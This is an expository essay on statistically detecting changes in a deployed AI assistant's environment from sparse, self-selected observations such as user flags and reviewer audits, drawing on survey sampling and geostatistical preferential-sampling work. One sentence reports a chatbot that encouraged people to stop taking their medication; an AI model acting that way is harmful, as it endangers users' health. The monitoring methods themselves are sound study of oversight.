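# Detecting a change in an AI system's deployment environment from sparse, self-selected observations

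## What has to be judged, and from which observations

Post-deployment monitoring is the measurement of an AI system after people have begun to use it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) use the term broadly in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to cover tracking, evaluation, data collection and information gathering. Developers monitor because tests before release cannot reproduce the range of real use, and because that use changes as new users arrive, existing users ask new things, and outside tools start to return different results. Factories and public health offices have long looked for changes of this kind. The difficulty with AI systems is that nobody looks at most of what a deployed system does, and the part people do look at is rarely a fair sample of the rest.

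The deployment environment is the whole population of users, inputs, tools and outcomes that a system meets in use, whether or not anyone observes them. The selection process is the rule or behaviour that decides which of those cases somebody observes. The measuring instrument is whatever turns an observed case into a recorded value, such as a reviewer with written guidelines or a classifier. When a number on a monitoring dashboard moves, the environment, the selection process or the instrument may have changed, and the analyst has to judge which.

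Suppose an assistant handles 50,000 conversations a week. In the developer's reference sample (observations from a period when the system worked acceptably), 2% of conversations included a question about a medication dose, which would be about 1,000 a week at this volume. Reviewers read every conversation that a user flags and have time for 200 more that they choose. The rest go unread. The developer wants to know whether the share of conversations with dose questions has changed. A change would be an environment shift, but it would be a harmful shift only if it worsened the system's performance or safety, for example because the new questions concern drugs that the assistant handles badly.

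### What reaches the observer

Write z for a single case, here one conversation. Let p_t(z) be the probability of such a case in the environment in week t, and s_t(z) the chance that somebody observes it. The distribution among the observed cases is then

q_t(z) = p_t(z) · s_t(z) / S_t

where S_t is the overall fraction of cases that somebody observes, and only makes the probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, solve it for p, because they want to train a model on a biased sample: give every observed case the weight S_t / s_t(z), and the true distribution comes back exactly. For this to work somebody has to know s_t, and s_t has to be above zero wherever p_t is. No weight can restore a kind of conversation that never reaches a reviewer.

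Change detection is difficult because the observer sees only the product of p and s. If q changes between two weeks, a change in p alone could explain it, and usually so could a change in s alone. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) treats a selected sample as another case of dataset shift, with the population as the source and the sample as the target. The mathematics of shift therefore cannot separate the two explanations without added information about the selection.

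For a yes-or-no property, the identity reduces to a form that *How to be fair?* (2024) derives for biased training data. The observed odds equal the true odds times δ, where δ is the chance of observing a case that has the property divided by the chance of observing one that lacks it. Doubling δ therefore doubles the observed odds, just as doubling the true odds would. For example, if the property is being a dose answer, and users flag dose answers more readily than recipes, δ is greater than one.

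*On the definition of informative vs. ignorable nuisance process* (2019) traces a definition of informative selection through the survey literature. Selection is informative when the observed distribution differs from the one that simple random sampling would have given. The developer can sometimes correct for this difference. Suppose reviewers read German conversations at twice the rate of English ones and choose only by language. The log records the language of every conversation, read or unread, so the developer can calculate the fraction read in each language and weight the read conversations accordingly. Selection that depends only on recorded features is called ignorable. Selection by user flags is probably not ignorable, because users flag a conversation for what was in it, and nobody has recorded that for the unread conversations.

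Reviewers' errors also distort the reported share. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of the dose conversations they read and wrongly count 1% of the others. If the true share is 2% and they read a random sample, they will report 2.8%. If the developer then rewrites the guidelines in a way that leads reviewers to wrongly count 2% of the others, the reported share rises to 3.8%, even though users are asking the same things as before.

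### Kinds of shift

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed the usual taxonomy of changes in the environment, which *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) restates. The taxonomy uses X for the features of a case and Y for its label. For the assistant, X is what the log records for every conversation (language, length, hour and app), and Y is whether the conversation contains a dose question.

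- Covariate shift: the mix of X changes, while the probability of Y given X stays the same. A promotion brings in more users of an app for carers, among whom dose questions were always common.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift: the share of Y changes, while cases with a given label look the way they always did. A wave of flu doubles the number of people who ask about paracetamol, and they ask in the usual way at the usual hours.
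- Concept shift: the relation between X and Y changes. A regulator reclassifies a food supplement as a medicine, and a question about two capsules a day, which did not count last month, counts now.

These can affect the 2% quite differently. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), an experimental study of methods for estimating the share of a class, further divides covariate shift into cases where the share of Y changes along with X and cases where it stays the same. An alarm based only on the features can therefore correctly report a change in X and still be irrelevant to the question about doses. According to the study, no known method for estimating shares was designed to withstand concept shift.

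Inferring the share from the logs, without reading conversations, is in general an ill-posed problem (Tasche, 2023), because different joint distributions of features and labels can match the observed features perfectly. Suppose that 30% of the assistant's conversations used to take place in the evening, that 4% of those contained a dose question, and that evening conversations now make up 33%. Under covariate shift, the dose share has gone from 2% to 2.1%. Under label shift, it has gone to about 12%, because only 60% of dose conversations happen in the evening, so it takes many more of them to raise the evening share by three points. The logs are identical in both cases. Choosing between the two estimates therefore requires an assumption. Tasche notes that people commonly base it on a view about causes, which amounts to choosing one of the two kinds of shift in advance.

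Concept shift is also hard to define when a type of conversation is absent from the reference sample, because there is no earlier relation between X and Y to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined in this case. It gives a replacement and a way to estimate it from finite samples.

### False alarms, power and delay

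A false alarm is a report of change when the environment has not changed. Power is the probability that a test reports a change of a given size when that change has happened. Detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between the change and the alarm.

Suppose the reviewers use their 200 free readings each week for a random audit, a sample drawn with known probabilities and without regard to flags or scores. Assume that the old 2% share is exact and that the reviewers make no mistakes. They expect to find four dose conversations, and they raise an alarm if they find nine or more. If the share hasn't changed, the binomial distribution gives a false alarm in 2.0% of weeks, or about one a year. If the share doubles to 4%, the chance of an alarm in any one week (the power) is 41%, so the average wait, counting the week of the alarm, is about two and a half weeks. Lowering the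 threshold to eight raises the power to 55% and cuts the average wait to less than two weeks, but a false alarm then comes about every twenty weeks. Changing the threshold can't reduce both the false alarms and the wait, but reading more conversations can.

### Few observations and unrepresentative ones

That last remedy works because the audit is merely sparse, meaning it has few observations. Observations are self-selected when their chance of being made depends on the cases themselves or on earlier decisions by the system or its monitors, and collecting more of them may not help at all.

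Suppose dose conversations are twice as likely as others to reach a reviewer, and the reviewers do not know this. If the true share is still 2%, the observed share will settle at 3.9%. With 100 conversations, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 7.7%, so a sensible reviewer would conclude nothing. Reading 10,000 narrows the interval to between 3.5% and 4.3% but does not correct the selection bias, so the same reviewer would wrongly conclude that the share of dose questions has doubled.

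Something close to this happened with surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with the official count of first doses. By May 2021 a survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high. A Census Bureau survey with 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, which the polling firm Ipsos had recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points at that date, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues explain the difference with an exact decomposition of the error of a sample mean:

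error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the population size, n the sample size, σ the standard deviation of the quantity in the population, and ρ the correlation between a person's value and whether the survey recorded it. This correlation is called the data defect correlation, and in a simple random sample it differs from zero only by chance.

Dividing this error by the standard error of a simple random sample of the same size gives roughly ρ√N, which depends on the size of the population rather than the size of the sample. With 50,000 conversations a week, a correlation of 0.01, too small for anyone to notice, puts the estimate 2.2 standard errors from the truth; with five million conversations, it is 22. (If δ stays fixed, as in the example of the doubled share, ρ grows with the sample, and so does the error measured in standard errors.) Bradley and colleagues put the Facebook survey's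 effective sample size for April 2021, meaning the size of the random sample that would have been equally accurate, below 10. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023), on the survey's international version, found an effective size of about 2 for a median of 25,000 responses. The pattern also appears in election polling. In a large poll before the 2024 US presidential election, *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found errors in Trump's share of more than ten standard errors in the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas, while the errors in Wyoming and Vermont were within the normal range.

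Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who ran the Facebook survey, point out in their reply, *Big data, big problems*, that they designed it to catch sudden rises in symptoms, and that a biased sample can do this as long as its bias stays constant or changes slowly. In the notation above, if s_t does not change, a change in q_t has to come from p_t. They report that the share of respondents who knew a sick person nearby tracked official case numbers well for much of the pandemic. They also report high correlations over time between their vaccination estimates and the official ones, but this is weaker evidence, since cumulative vaccination can only go up and almost any survey's estimates would have risen with it.

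Bradley and colleagues had already objected that the errors grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the estimated change was wrong as well. I do not think the arithmetic supports that conclusion.

If vaccinated people are always twice as likely to respond as unvaccinated people, the survey is 4.5 points too high when true uptake is 5%, and 17 points too high when it is 50%. The error grows even though selection has not changed. The observed odds are double the true odds throughout, so comparing the odds in January and May would have given the right result. This does not prove that selection was constant in 2021, but Reinhart and Tibshirani are right that a growing ρ does not establish a change in the sampling. A monitor who only wants to detect change can therefore use unrepresentative observations, provided that they stay unrepresentative in the same way. The survey researchers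 could check this against an official count, but the developer of the assistant has no such benchmark unless the reviewers create one by random audit.

### Who does the selecting

Users make the first selection by choosing when to give feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a coding assistant through about 6,300 conversations over nine weeks. They pressed thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), and in 2% of conversations. Whether and how users rate a turn depends heavily on the situation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on chat models in production, reports that users tend not to rate a turn when the model asks a clarifying question and tend to rate when saying goodbye. It also reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between romantic role-play and image generation. Feedback habits also differ between services. *User Feedback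 in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines two public chat collections and finds feedback concentrated in later turns in one and spread more evenly in the other. A participant in the workshops behind the NIST report expected only unhappy people to answer pop-up surveys.

In addition, a user who receives a wrong dose may well not know that it is wrong, and so has no reason to flag it. User reports are still valuable because a handful of complaints can establish that a failure exists, however unusual the people who complain, though not how common it is. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes a chatbot that encouraged people to stop taking their medication, which OpenAI noticed because enough users complained about it online.

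Consent and privacy rules remove cases before a reviewer can choose among them. Rao and colleagues cite legal limits on sharing logs that contain personal data, and promises to enterprise customers that block sharing altogether. If a hospital uses the assistant under such a contract, its conversations, which presumably include many dose questions, have s_t = 0. A laboratory creates the same kind of gap when it leaves some of its traffic out of its analyses. A new default in the consent settings can also change the observed population overnight, even if users keep asking the same questions.

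Reviewers select their observations when they choose which 200 conversations to read. A reviewer who is worried about medication will search for "mg" and find many conversations about doses. If the same reviewer is worried about self-harm the next week and searches for that instead, conversations about doses will seem to have become rarer. Workshop participants related this to the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get.

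The system also affects which observations the developer gets. Its classifier may decide which conversations enter the review queue, and its answers affect what users do next. Suppose an update makes the assistant ask about age and weight before it names a dose. If users seldom rate clarifying questions, as *CharacterFlywheel* found, dose conversations will receive fewer ratings after the update even if the number of conversations stays the same. The developer will most want to compare the weeks before and after the update, but the ratings from those weeks are the least suited to that comparison because the update changed how often users rate.

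## Working out how the observations were selected

A conversation passes through several filters before anyone observes it. An analyst can list them by following one conversation from its last message to the label on the dashboard. For each filter, the list should state what it depends on and whether its inclusion probability (the chance that a case gets through) is known, estimable or unknown. It is known if the developer set it, and estimable if the developer has data from which to calculate it. For the assistant, the list might look like this:

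| Filter | What it depends on | Inclusion probability |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and consent | Customer and account settings | Known: 0 or 1 for each account |
| Storage | Outages, and deletion by users | Estimable for outages, unknown for deletions |
| User's flag | The content, the user's reaction, the place of the button | Unknown from flags alone, estimable with a random audit |
| Classifier queue | The classifier's score and the threshold | Known if the log keeps both |
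| Reviewer's own search | Whatever worries the reviewer that week | Unknown |
| Random audit | A random number | Known: 200 in 50,000, or 0.4% |
| Labelling | Whether the reviewer finishes and can decide | Estimable, because the developer can count unfinished cases |

Every conversation has to pass the contract, storage and labelling filters, so their probabilities multiply. If any of them is zero, the product is zero. Otherwise, if any is unknown, the product is unknown. Flags, the classifier queue, searches and audits are alternative routes to a reviewer, and the developer should keep their results separate. Suppose reviewers find 100 dose conversations among 590 flags and four more in an audit of 200. The pooled share is 13.2%. If a reviewer is away and the audit shrinks to 100 conversations, two of them about doses, the pooled share rises to 14.8%, even though users and the assistant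 are behaving as before.

The list also needs the date of each change. A new consent default, a larger flag button or a lower classifier threshold can each shift a number on the dashboard, and the dates let an analyst check whether any of these changes coincided with the shift.

### When recorded features are enough

*A Look into the Problem of Preferential Sampling* (Vedensky, Parker and Holan, 2022) explains why an analyst of survey or spatial data can ignore selection that depends only on recorded features. The probability of the whole data set has one factor for the values and one for the selection. If the selection does not depend on the values, its factor contains no information about them, and the analyst can leave it out. Otherwise, the analyst has to keep the factor and model how the selection worked.

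Post-stratification is a standard correction for ignorable selection. The analyst divides the population into cells, averages the observed cases within each cell, and combines the averages in proportion to the cells' true sizes. Vedensky and colleagues note that spatial researchers can rarely expect to know those sizes. The assistant's developer does know them, because the log counts every conversation by app and language.

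However, knowing the cell sizes does not make user flags ignorable. Suppose the app for carers has 10,000 conversations a week, 6% of them with dose questions, and the general app has 40,000, with 1%. Together they again have 1,000 dose conversations, or 2% of the total. In both apps, users flag 10% of dose conversations and 1% of the others, so doses make up 39% of the flags in the carers' app and 9.2% in the general app. Weighting these shares by app size gives an estimate of 15.1%, compared with 16.9% without correction and a true share of 2%. Post-stratification removes very little of the error because, within each app, users still flag dose conversations at ten times the rate of others.

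The same difficulty arises with spatial data. Vedensky and colleagues describe a simulation by Gelfand and colleagues in which pollution monitoring sites were placed according to population density. Adding population density to the model did little to reduce the bias. Vedensky and colleagues also cite Conn and colleagues, who studied animal populations and concluded that recorded features often explain too little of the variation for adding them to the model to work. It does work when people deliberately choose sites by a recorded feature and the analyst includes that feature in the model, as with reviewers who choose conversations only by language.

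### What the flags can and cannot show

Take the flagging rates above as correct for the reference period. Users flag 100 of the 1,000 dose conversations and 490 of the 49,000 others. One week, the share of flags that concern doses jumps from 16.9% to 29.4%. Two explanations fit:

| | True share | Flagging rate, doses | Flagging rate, others | Total flags | Doses among flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
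| Reference period | 2% | 10% | 1% | 590 | 16.9% |
| Users ask about doses more | 4% | 10% | 1% | 680 | 29.4% |
| Users flag doses more | 2% | 20.4% | 1% | 694 | 29.4% |

The flagging rate could double if, for example, a newspaper reported that a chatbot had recommended a dangerous dose. The assistant's users would ask the same questions as before but check the answers more suspiciously.

The total volume does not help much either. The two explanations differ by 14 flags, and chance alone typically moves the weekly total by about 26. Averaging over many weeks would reduce the noise, but the comparison also assumes that users flag exactly 1% of the other conversations. If they flag 0.98% of those and 20% of dose conversations, the reviewers will receive 480 ordinary flags and 200 dose flags, just as they would after a real doubling. The developer has to estimate three unknowns (the true share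 and two flagging rates) from two counts each week. More weeks make the counts more precise but do not provide a third equation.

The developer can check part of this explanation, because the log gives the flagging rate for each app, language and hour. If the rate has risen in every app and at every hour since the button moved, the move is the likely cause. These rates will not clearly show a change in how users react to answers about doses in particular.

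### How large a change in selection would explain the result

The flagged odds are the true odds multiplied by δ, which here is the rate at which users flag dose conversations divided by the rate at which they flag the others. In the reference period, the flagged odds are 100/490, or 0.204, and δ is 10, so the true odds are 0.0204, which corresponds to 2%. After the jump, the flagged odds are 200/480, or 0.417, which is 2.04 times as high. A 2.04-fold rise in δ would therefore explain the whole change.

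A sensitivity analysis repeats this calculation for a range of values of δ. If δ is still 10, the true share is now 4%. If δ has risen to 15, the share is 2.7%, and if it has risen to 30, the share has fallen to 1.4%. The developer can then ask whether users could plausibly have become twice as selective in a week, which would explain the flags without any change in the true share. Because the flags also vary by chance, a smaller rise in δ might be enough. With one week of flags on each side, the 95% interval for the rise in the flagged odds runs from 1.56 to 2.68, so δ might need to rise only 1.56-fold.

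The economist Charles Manski developed a more cautious approach, which assumes nothing about the cases that nobody observed. In the reference period, reviewers found 100 dose conversations among the flagged ones and left 49,410 conversations unread. Anywhere from none to all of the unread conversations could concern doses, so the true share lies between 0.2% and 99.0%. After the jump, it lies between 0.4% and 99.0%. These bounds are correct if the reviewers make no mistakes, but they don't show whether the share rose or fell. The width of each interval is the fraction of conversations that nobody read.

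Assumptions narrow the bounds, and some are easier to defend than others. If users flag dose conversations at least as readily as other conversations, δ is at least one, and the upper bounds fall to 16.9% before the jump and 29.4% after it. If δ is between 5 and 20 in each period, the share was between 1.0% and 3.9% before the jump and is between 2.0% and 7.7% now. These intervals still overlap, so the developer cannot be sure the share rose.

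An assumption about the change in δ is much more useful than one about its level. Suppose the developer assumes that δ has changed by a factor of at most 1.5 in either direction. Ignoring chance variation in the counts, the true odds must then have risen by a factor of between 1.36 and 3.06, whatever δ was to begin with. This conclusion depends entirely on the limit of 1.5, which the flags alone can't establish. The developer could base it on, for example, earlier periods that had both flags and a random audit.

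### Preferential sampling

Geostatisticians have studied the same problem in more detail. They estimate a quantity, such as the concentration of a pollutant, across a region from measurements at a limited number of sites. Sampling is preferential when the choice of sites depends on the quantity itself, even after accounting for the sites' recorded features. A mining company samples preferentially when it drills where it expects rich ore.

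Diggle, Menezes and Su (2009), in *Geostatistical Inference Under Preferential Sampling*, proposed the model on which most later work builds. It has an unobserved surface S(x), which gives the deviation from the average at each place x and varies smoothly and randomly according to a normal distribution. A measurement at site x_i is

Y_i = μ + S(x_i) + error

where μ is the overall mean. The sites themselves are also random, with a density at x of

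λ(x) = exp(α + βS(x))

The parameter α sets the overall number of sites, and β sets how strongly their locations depend on the surface. If β is zero, the analyst can ignore how the sites were chosen. If β is positive, sites concentrate where the values are high.

Diggle and colleagues simulated 100 sites on a square, with β = 2 and a surface whose standard deviation was about 1.2. At those values, a place one standard deviation above the mean is nearly twelve times as likely to receive a site as an average place. Over 500 simulations, a standard mapping method overestimated the value near the centre of the square by about 1.0 on average. With randomly located sites, there was no detectable bias. Sites that were just as clustered, but whose clusters were unrelated to the measured values, roughly doubled the typical error compared with random sites but also produced no detectable bias. An uneven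 map of sites is therefore not enough to show preferential sampling.

Preferential sampling can also make a trend hard to interpret. Diggle and colleagues analysed two surveys of lead in moss in Galicia, north-western Spain. The 1997 survey had 63 sites, placed more densely where the researchers expected steep changes in concentration. The 2000 survey had 132 sites on a nearly regular grid. The mean lead concentration fell from 4.72 to 2.15 micrograms per gram between the surveys. Pollution might have fallen, or the 1997 survey might have oversampled polluted places.

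Using a joint model of both surveys, they attributed the fall to lower pollution. The estimated mean for the whole region fell from 1.515 to 0.762 on the logarithmic scale, so lead roughly halved. The estimate of β for 1997 was −2.2, which means the survey had favoured places with less lead. This was unexpected, because most of the sites were in the more industrial north.

But the sign of β depends on Diggle and colleagues' assumption that the regional mean could differ between the two years. If they had required it to stay the same, the higher readings in 1997 would have forced β to be positive, implying that the survey was biased towards polluted places. They chose between these accounts partly by comparing areas within the 1997 survey, where readings were lower in the heavily sampled north than in the south. That supports a negative β, but the south had only 16 sites.

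### A network that lost its cleanest sites

The Galician surveys were three years apart, but a monitoring network that operates for decades gives administrators many more opportunities to select sites. *A general theory for preferential sampling in environmental networks* (Watson, Zidek and Shaddick, 2018) studies the British network for black smoke, which comes largely from burning coal. The network grew from 800 sites in 1962 to 1,275 in 1971, then shrank to 563 in 1986, 225 in 1996 and 65 in 2006. The mean reading fell from 80 micrograms per cubic metre in 1966 to 19 in 1986 and 9 in 1996. The sites that closed tended to have the lowest readings.

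Such closures hide part of an improvement. Suppose five sites read 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20, for a mean of 60. Pollution then halves everywhere, and the administrators close the two cleanest sites. The other three now read 50, 40 and 30, so the network's mean falls to 40, a drop of a third rather than half.

Watson and colleagues modelled pollution and the decisions about monitoring sites together. In their model, a site's chance of operating in a given year depends on whether it operated the year before, whether another site was nearby, the general willingness to monitor at the time, and the estimated pollution there the year before. The model has separate rules for opening sites and keeping them, since administrators may have had different reasons for each.

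The researchers also had to decide which places the administrators could have chosen. They first used only the 1,466 locations that had a working monitor at some point between 1966 and 1996, to test whether the network shrank selectively. They then added a grid of imaginary sites about five kilometres apart across Great Britain, to test whether the network had ever represented the country. They found that it had not, and conclude that the network may have led to severe over-reporting of the population's average exposure. For the assistant, the equivalent choice is between all conversations and only those a reviewer could have opened. If a hospital's contract keeps its conversations private, an audit can be perfectly representative of the conversations open to review and still miss a change at the hospital.

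*Reducing estimation bias in adaptively changing monitoring networks with preferential site selection* (Zidek, Shaddick and Taylor, 2014) estimates each site's chance of selection from the network's history and gives more weight to readings from sites that were unlikely to be selected. According to *Comment on Article by Ferreira and Gamerman* (Zidek, 2015), this adjustment greatly reduced the estimated annual averages in some years, along with the estimated number of sites that broke the regulatory limit.

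### Testing for preferential sampling

Joint models like these are slow and difficult to fit. Watson (2020), in *A fast Monte Carlo test for preferential sampling*, offers a simpler check, based on the fact that preferential sampling crowds sites together where the values are high (or low). The test has five steps:

1. Estimate the surface from the measurements with any standard method, as if the sampling were not preferential.
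2. For each site, calculate the average distance to its K nearest neighbours.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between these distances and the estimated surface at the sites. If sites cluster where values are high, the correlation is negative.
4. Fit a model of site locations that may use recorded features such as population density but not the surface. Simulate many sets of sites from it and calculate the same correlation for each.
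5. Report the proportion of simulated correlations that are more extreme than the real one. This is the p-value.

The simulations are necessary because neighbouring places have similar values. An ordinary test of rank correlation treats the sites as independent, and Watson found that it raised false alarms far more often than the intended 5%. The Monte Carlo version kept the false alarm rate at or below 5% in all his simulations and could have high power with as few as 50 sites. It needs the surface to vary smoothly and the density of sites to consistently rise or consistently fall with it.

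The test gave p-values of 0.01 or less for the British network in 1966 at every K from 2 to 8, but 0.28 at K = 1. Adjusting for population density made almost no difference, so the concentration of sites in cities does not fully explain the preference. The results for Galicia in 1997 were weaker, with p-values rising from 0.01 at K = 1 to 0.09 at K = 8. Diggle and colleagues had used their full model on the same survey and reported a p-value below 0.001. Since Watson tested only for a negative preference in Galicia and did not correct for trying eight values of K, his test on its own gives only moderate support for their finding.

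A high p-value does not show that selection is ignorable. The test loses much of its power when a recorded feature strongly affects the choice of sites, and it can fail almost completely when that feature and the surface both vary slowly across the region. It would also miss a selection rule that favours both very high and very low values. Watson also warns that the test needs adjusting for networks that keep the same sites from year to year, because the yearly choices are not independent.

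### Estimates that survive

Some results remain valid even if the sampling is preferential. *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the model of Diggle and colleagues so that the density of sites can depend on a second random surface, correlated with the first. It proves that, in a large enough region, ordinary least squares still correctly estimates every regression coefficient except the intercept. Estimates of the semi-variogram, which is half the average squared difference between values a given distance apart, also remain valid.

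This is because, under these assumptions, preferential sampling raises the expected value at every observed site by the same amount. In the original model this amount is βσ², where σ² is the variance of the surface. Slopes and semi-variograms depend only on differences between sites, so the constant cancels. The intercept sets the overall level, so it absorbs the whole constant.

This seems to contradict the simulation by Diggle and colleagues, who found a severe bias in the semi-variogram. The results probably differ because of the size of the region. The proof applies to a region that keeps growing, whereas the simulation used a small square. Nearly all of its sites were in a few high areas, so they covered only a narrow range of values.

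Lu and colleagues also propose a correction for the intercept, based on comparing readings at crowded and isolated sites. In one set of 100 simulations with a true intercept of 1, the standard method gave 1.39 on average and theirs gave 1.06. A full model of the selection gave 0.96 but took about twelve minutes per run, compared with just over a second. They then made the dependence between sites and values more complicated than the full model allows. They emphasise that their method estimated the variance and range of the surface better than the full model did. However, the full model was closer on the intercept, with 1.07 against 1.21, and the intercept matters most to anyone who wants to know the overall level of pollution, or of dose questions.

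Selection preserves a trend over time only if it is equally strong throughout. If β doubles between two surveys while the variance stays the same, the constant also doubles, and the difference looks like a rise in the quantity itself. This is analogous to a change in δ.

### Why the data cannot confirm a correction

Every correction above replaces missing information about the selection with an assumption. Post-stratification assumes that, within a cell, the chance of observing a case does not depend on its content. The sensitivity analysis assumes a range for δ. The model of Diggle and colleagues assumes that the density of sites grows exponentially with the surface. *Exact Bayesian Inference for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling* (da Silva and Gamerman, 2022) instead assumes that the density rises towards a maximum, which makes exact calculation possible. A maximum is also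 more realistic for flags, because the share of cases that users flag cannot exceed 100%.

An analyst cannot tell from the observed values alone which assumption is right, because those values reflect only the product of population and selection. Every selection rule that is never zero fits them equally well, and each implies a different population. Assuming a shape for the population excludes some of these rules, but it may not settle how strong the selection was. If the population is normal with variance σ² and the chance of selecting a value x is proportional to exp(βx), the observed values are also normal, with the same variance and a mean that is higher by βσ². The shape of their histogram therefore does not reveal β.

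Spatial researchers can estimate β because they have the sites' locations as well as the readings. They have to assume that sites cluster because of the surface, but sites also cluster for other reasons. Zidek objects that no such model is "anything like the right model", since real committees follow guidelines and consider factors such as the distance to a highway. He suggests testing a more flexible rule, in which the density can also depend on the square of the surface. Watson and colleagues include terms for influences on site selection that are unrelated to pollution, because leaving them out can exaggerate the preference. The assistant's developer has less information, because flagged conversations have no locations. An analyst could use similarity between conversations in place of distance, but would then have to assume that flagging varies smoothly with similarity.

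A second sample, selected in a known way, would help much more. Diggle and colleagues found that the 1997 survey alone determined β poorly, and that adding the 2000 grid made the model more stable. They thought an analyst without such a sample could treat β as a sensitivity parameter, much as the developer treated δ above.

The random audit can serve the same purpose for the assistant as the grid did for Galicia. At 200 conversations a week, reviewers will read 10,400 in a year, of which about 208 will concern doses. The true share is then between roughly 1.7% and 2.3%. Since reviewers also read every flag, they know how many dose conversations users flagged, and dividing that number by the estimated total number of dose conversations gives a flagging rate between 9% and 12%. When the share of dose questions among the flags next jumps to 29.4%, the developer can check the audits from the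 following four weeks. They should contain about 32 dose conversations if the true share has doubled, and about 16 if only the flagging has changed.

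## Comparing a small recent sample with a reference sample

With four weeks of random audits and a 5% false alarm rate, the developer detects a doubling of the dose share 94% of the time. But a month is a long wait if the assistant handles the new questions badly. A shorter wait means a smaller sample, which makes it matter more what the developer compares and how reviewers chose the conversations.

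### How many conversations the comparison needs

A single week's audit of 200 catches a doubling only 55% of the time at the same false alarm rate. To plan a larger sample, statisticians usually start from the power they want. For a test of whether a share has risen from p₀ to p₁, the normal approximation gives

n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

where z_α is 1.645 for a 5% false alarm rate and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power. A rise from 2% to 4% needs about 390 conversations, or two weeks of audits. An exact binomial calculation gives about 425, because counts are whole numbers and the developer cannot set the false alarm rate at precisely 5%.

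Detecting smaller changes requires reading many more conversations. A rise from 2% to 3% needs about 1,400 conversations, and a rise from 2% to 2.5% needs about 5,200, which is half a year of audits. The sample size formula divides by the square of the difference between the shares, so halving the difference nearly quadruples the number of conversations needed.

The formula also assumes the old share is known exactly. If the developer must estimate it from a reference sample the same size as the new one, each sample needs about 900 conversations. With a year of audits (10,400 conversations) as the reference, the new sample needs only a little over 400. These figures are for a single comparison, and a developer who repeats it every week will accumulate false alarms.

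Some events are so rare that the audit contains none. Suppose reviewers have never found a conversation in which the assistant recommended a lethal dose. If the true share of such conversations is p, the chance that n random conversations include none is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After one audit of 200 conversations that finds none, the share could still be 1.5%, or 750 conversations a week. After a year of audits that find none, the limit is 0.03%, or about 14 a week.

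By the same rule, reviewers have to read 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one example of something that happens once in 1,000. If they recognise only 90% of the cases they read, the upper limit rises to 3/(0.9n), which is 1.7% for a single audit. The rule requires a random sample, so reading 590 flagged conversations without finding a lethal dose does not put an upper limit on the share of all conversations that contain one. A user who receives a lethal dose may not know that anything is wrong, and so may not flag the conversation.

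### Tests for a change that nobody has specified

Counting dose questions helps only if somebody thought to do it. To detect other changes, the developer can compare the whole distribution of new conversations with that of the reference sample. A two-sample test assumes that both samples come from the same distribution and raises an alarm if the difference between them would be unlikely under that assumption.

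Comparing a recent sample with a reference sample differs from scoring each conversation for strangeness. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes the two as window-level and sample-level detection. A question about paracetamol is not strange, so an outlier detector should ignore it, but if there are suddenly twice as many such questions, the distribution has changed.

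Text and images have too many dimensions to compare directly, so analysts first reduce the number of dimensions. A language model can convert each conversation into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for conversations with similar content. Analysts may then shorten this list further, or replace it with a classifier's probabilities for a few dozen topics.

**Kernel maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares similarities between pairs of cases. The kernel κ is a function that equals 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 for very different ones. A common choice is exp(−distance²/σ), with σ set from the typical distance between cases. The test has four steps:

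1. Calculate the average similarity between pairs of old conversations, between pairs of new ones, and between old and new ones.
2. Add the first two averages and subtract twice the third. The result estimates MMD², which is zero if the distributions are the same.
3. Pool the conversations, shuffle the labels "old" and "new" at random, and repeat the calculation many times.
4. Report how often a shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.

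With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) used between 60 and 80 shuffles in one set of experiments, so those p-values could not fall below about 1.2%. This limit is low enough for a single test at 5%, but not for a strict correction across dozens of tests.

**Tests on a classifier's outputs** reuse a model that the developer already has. Suppose a topic classifier gives each conversation a probability for each of 30 topics. For each topic, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new probabilities. Running 30 tests gives 30 chances of a false alarm, so under the Bonferroni correction the developer declares a change only if at least one p-value is below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017.

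The analyst can also train **a classifier to tell old conversations from new ones**, using half of each sample for training and the other half for testing. If the periods are the same and the test set is half old and half new, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. With 200 test conversations, 113 or more correct predictions trigger an alarm at the 5% level.

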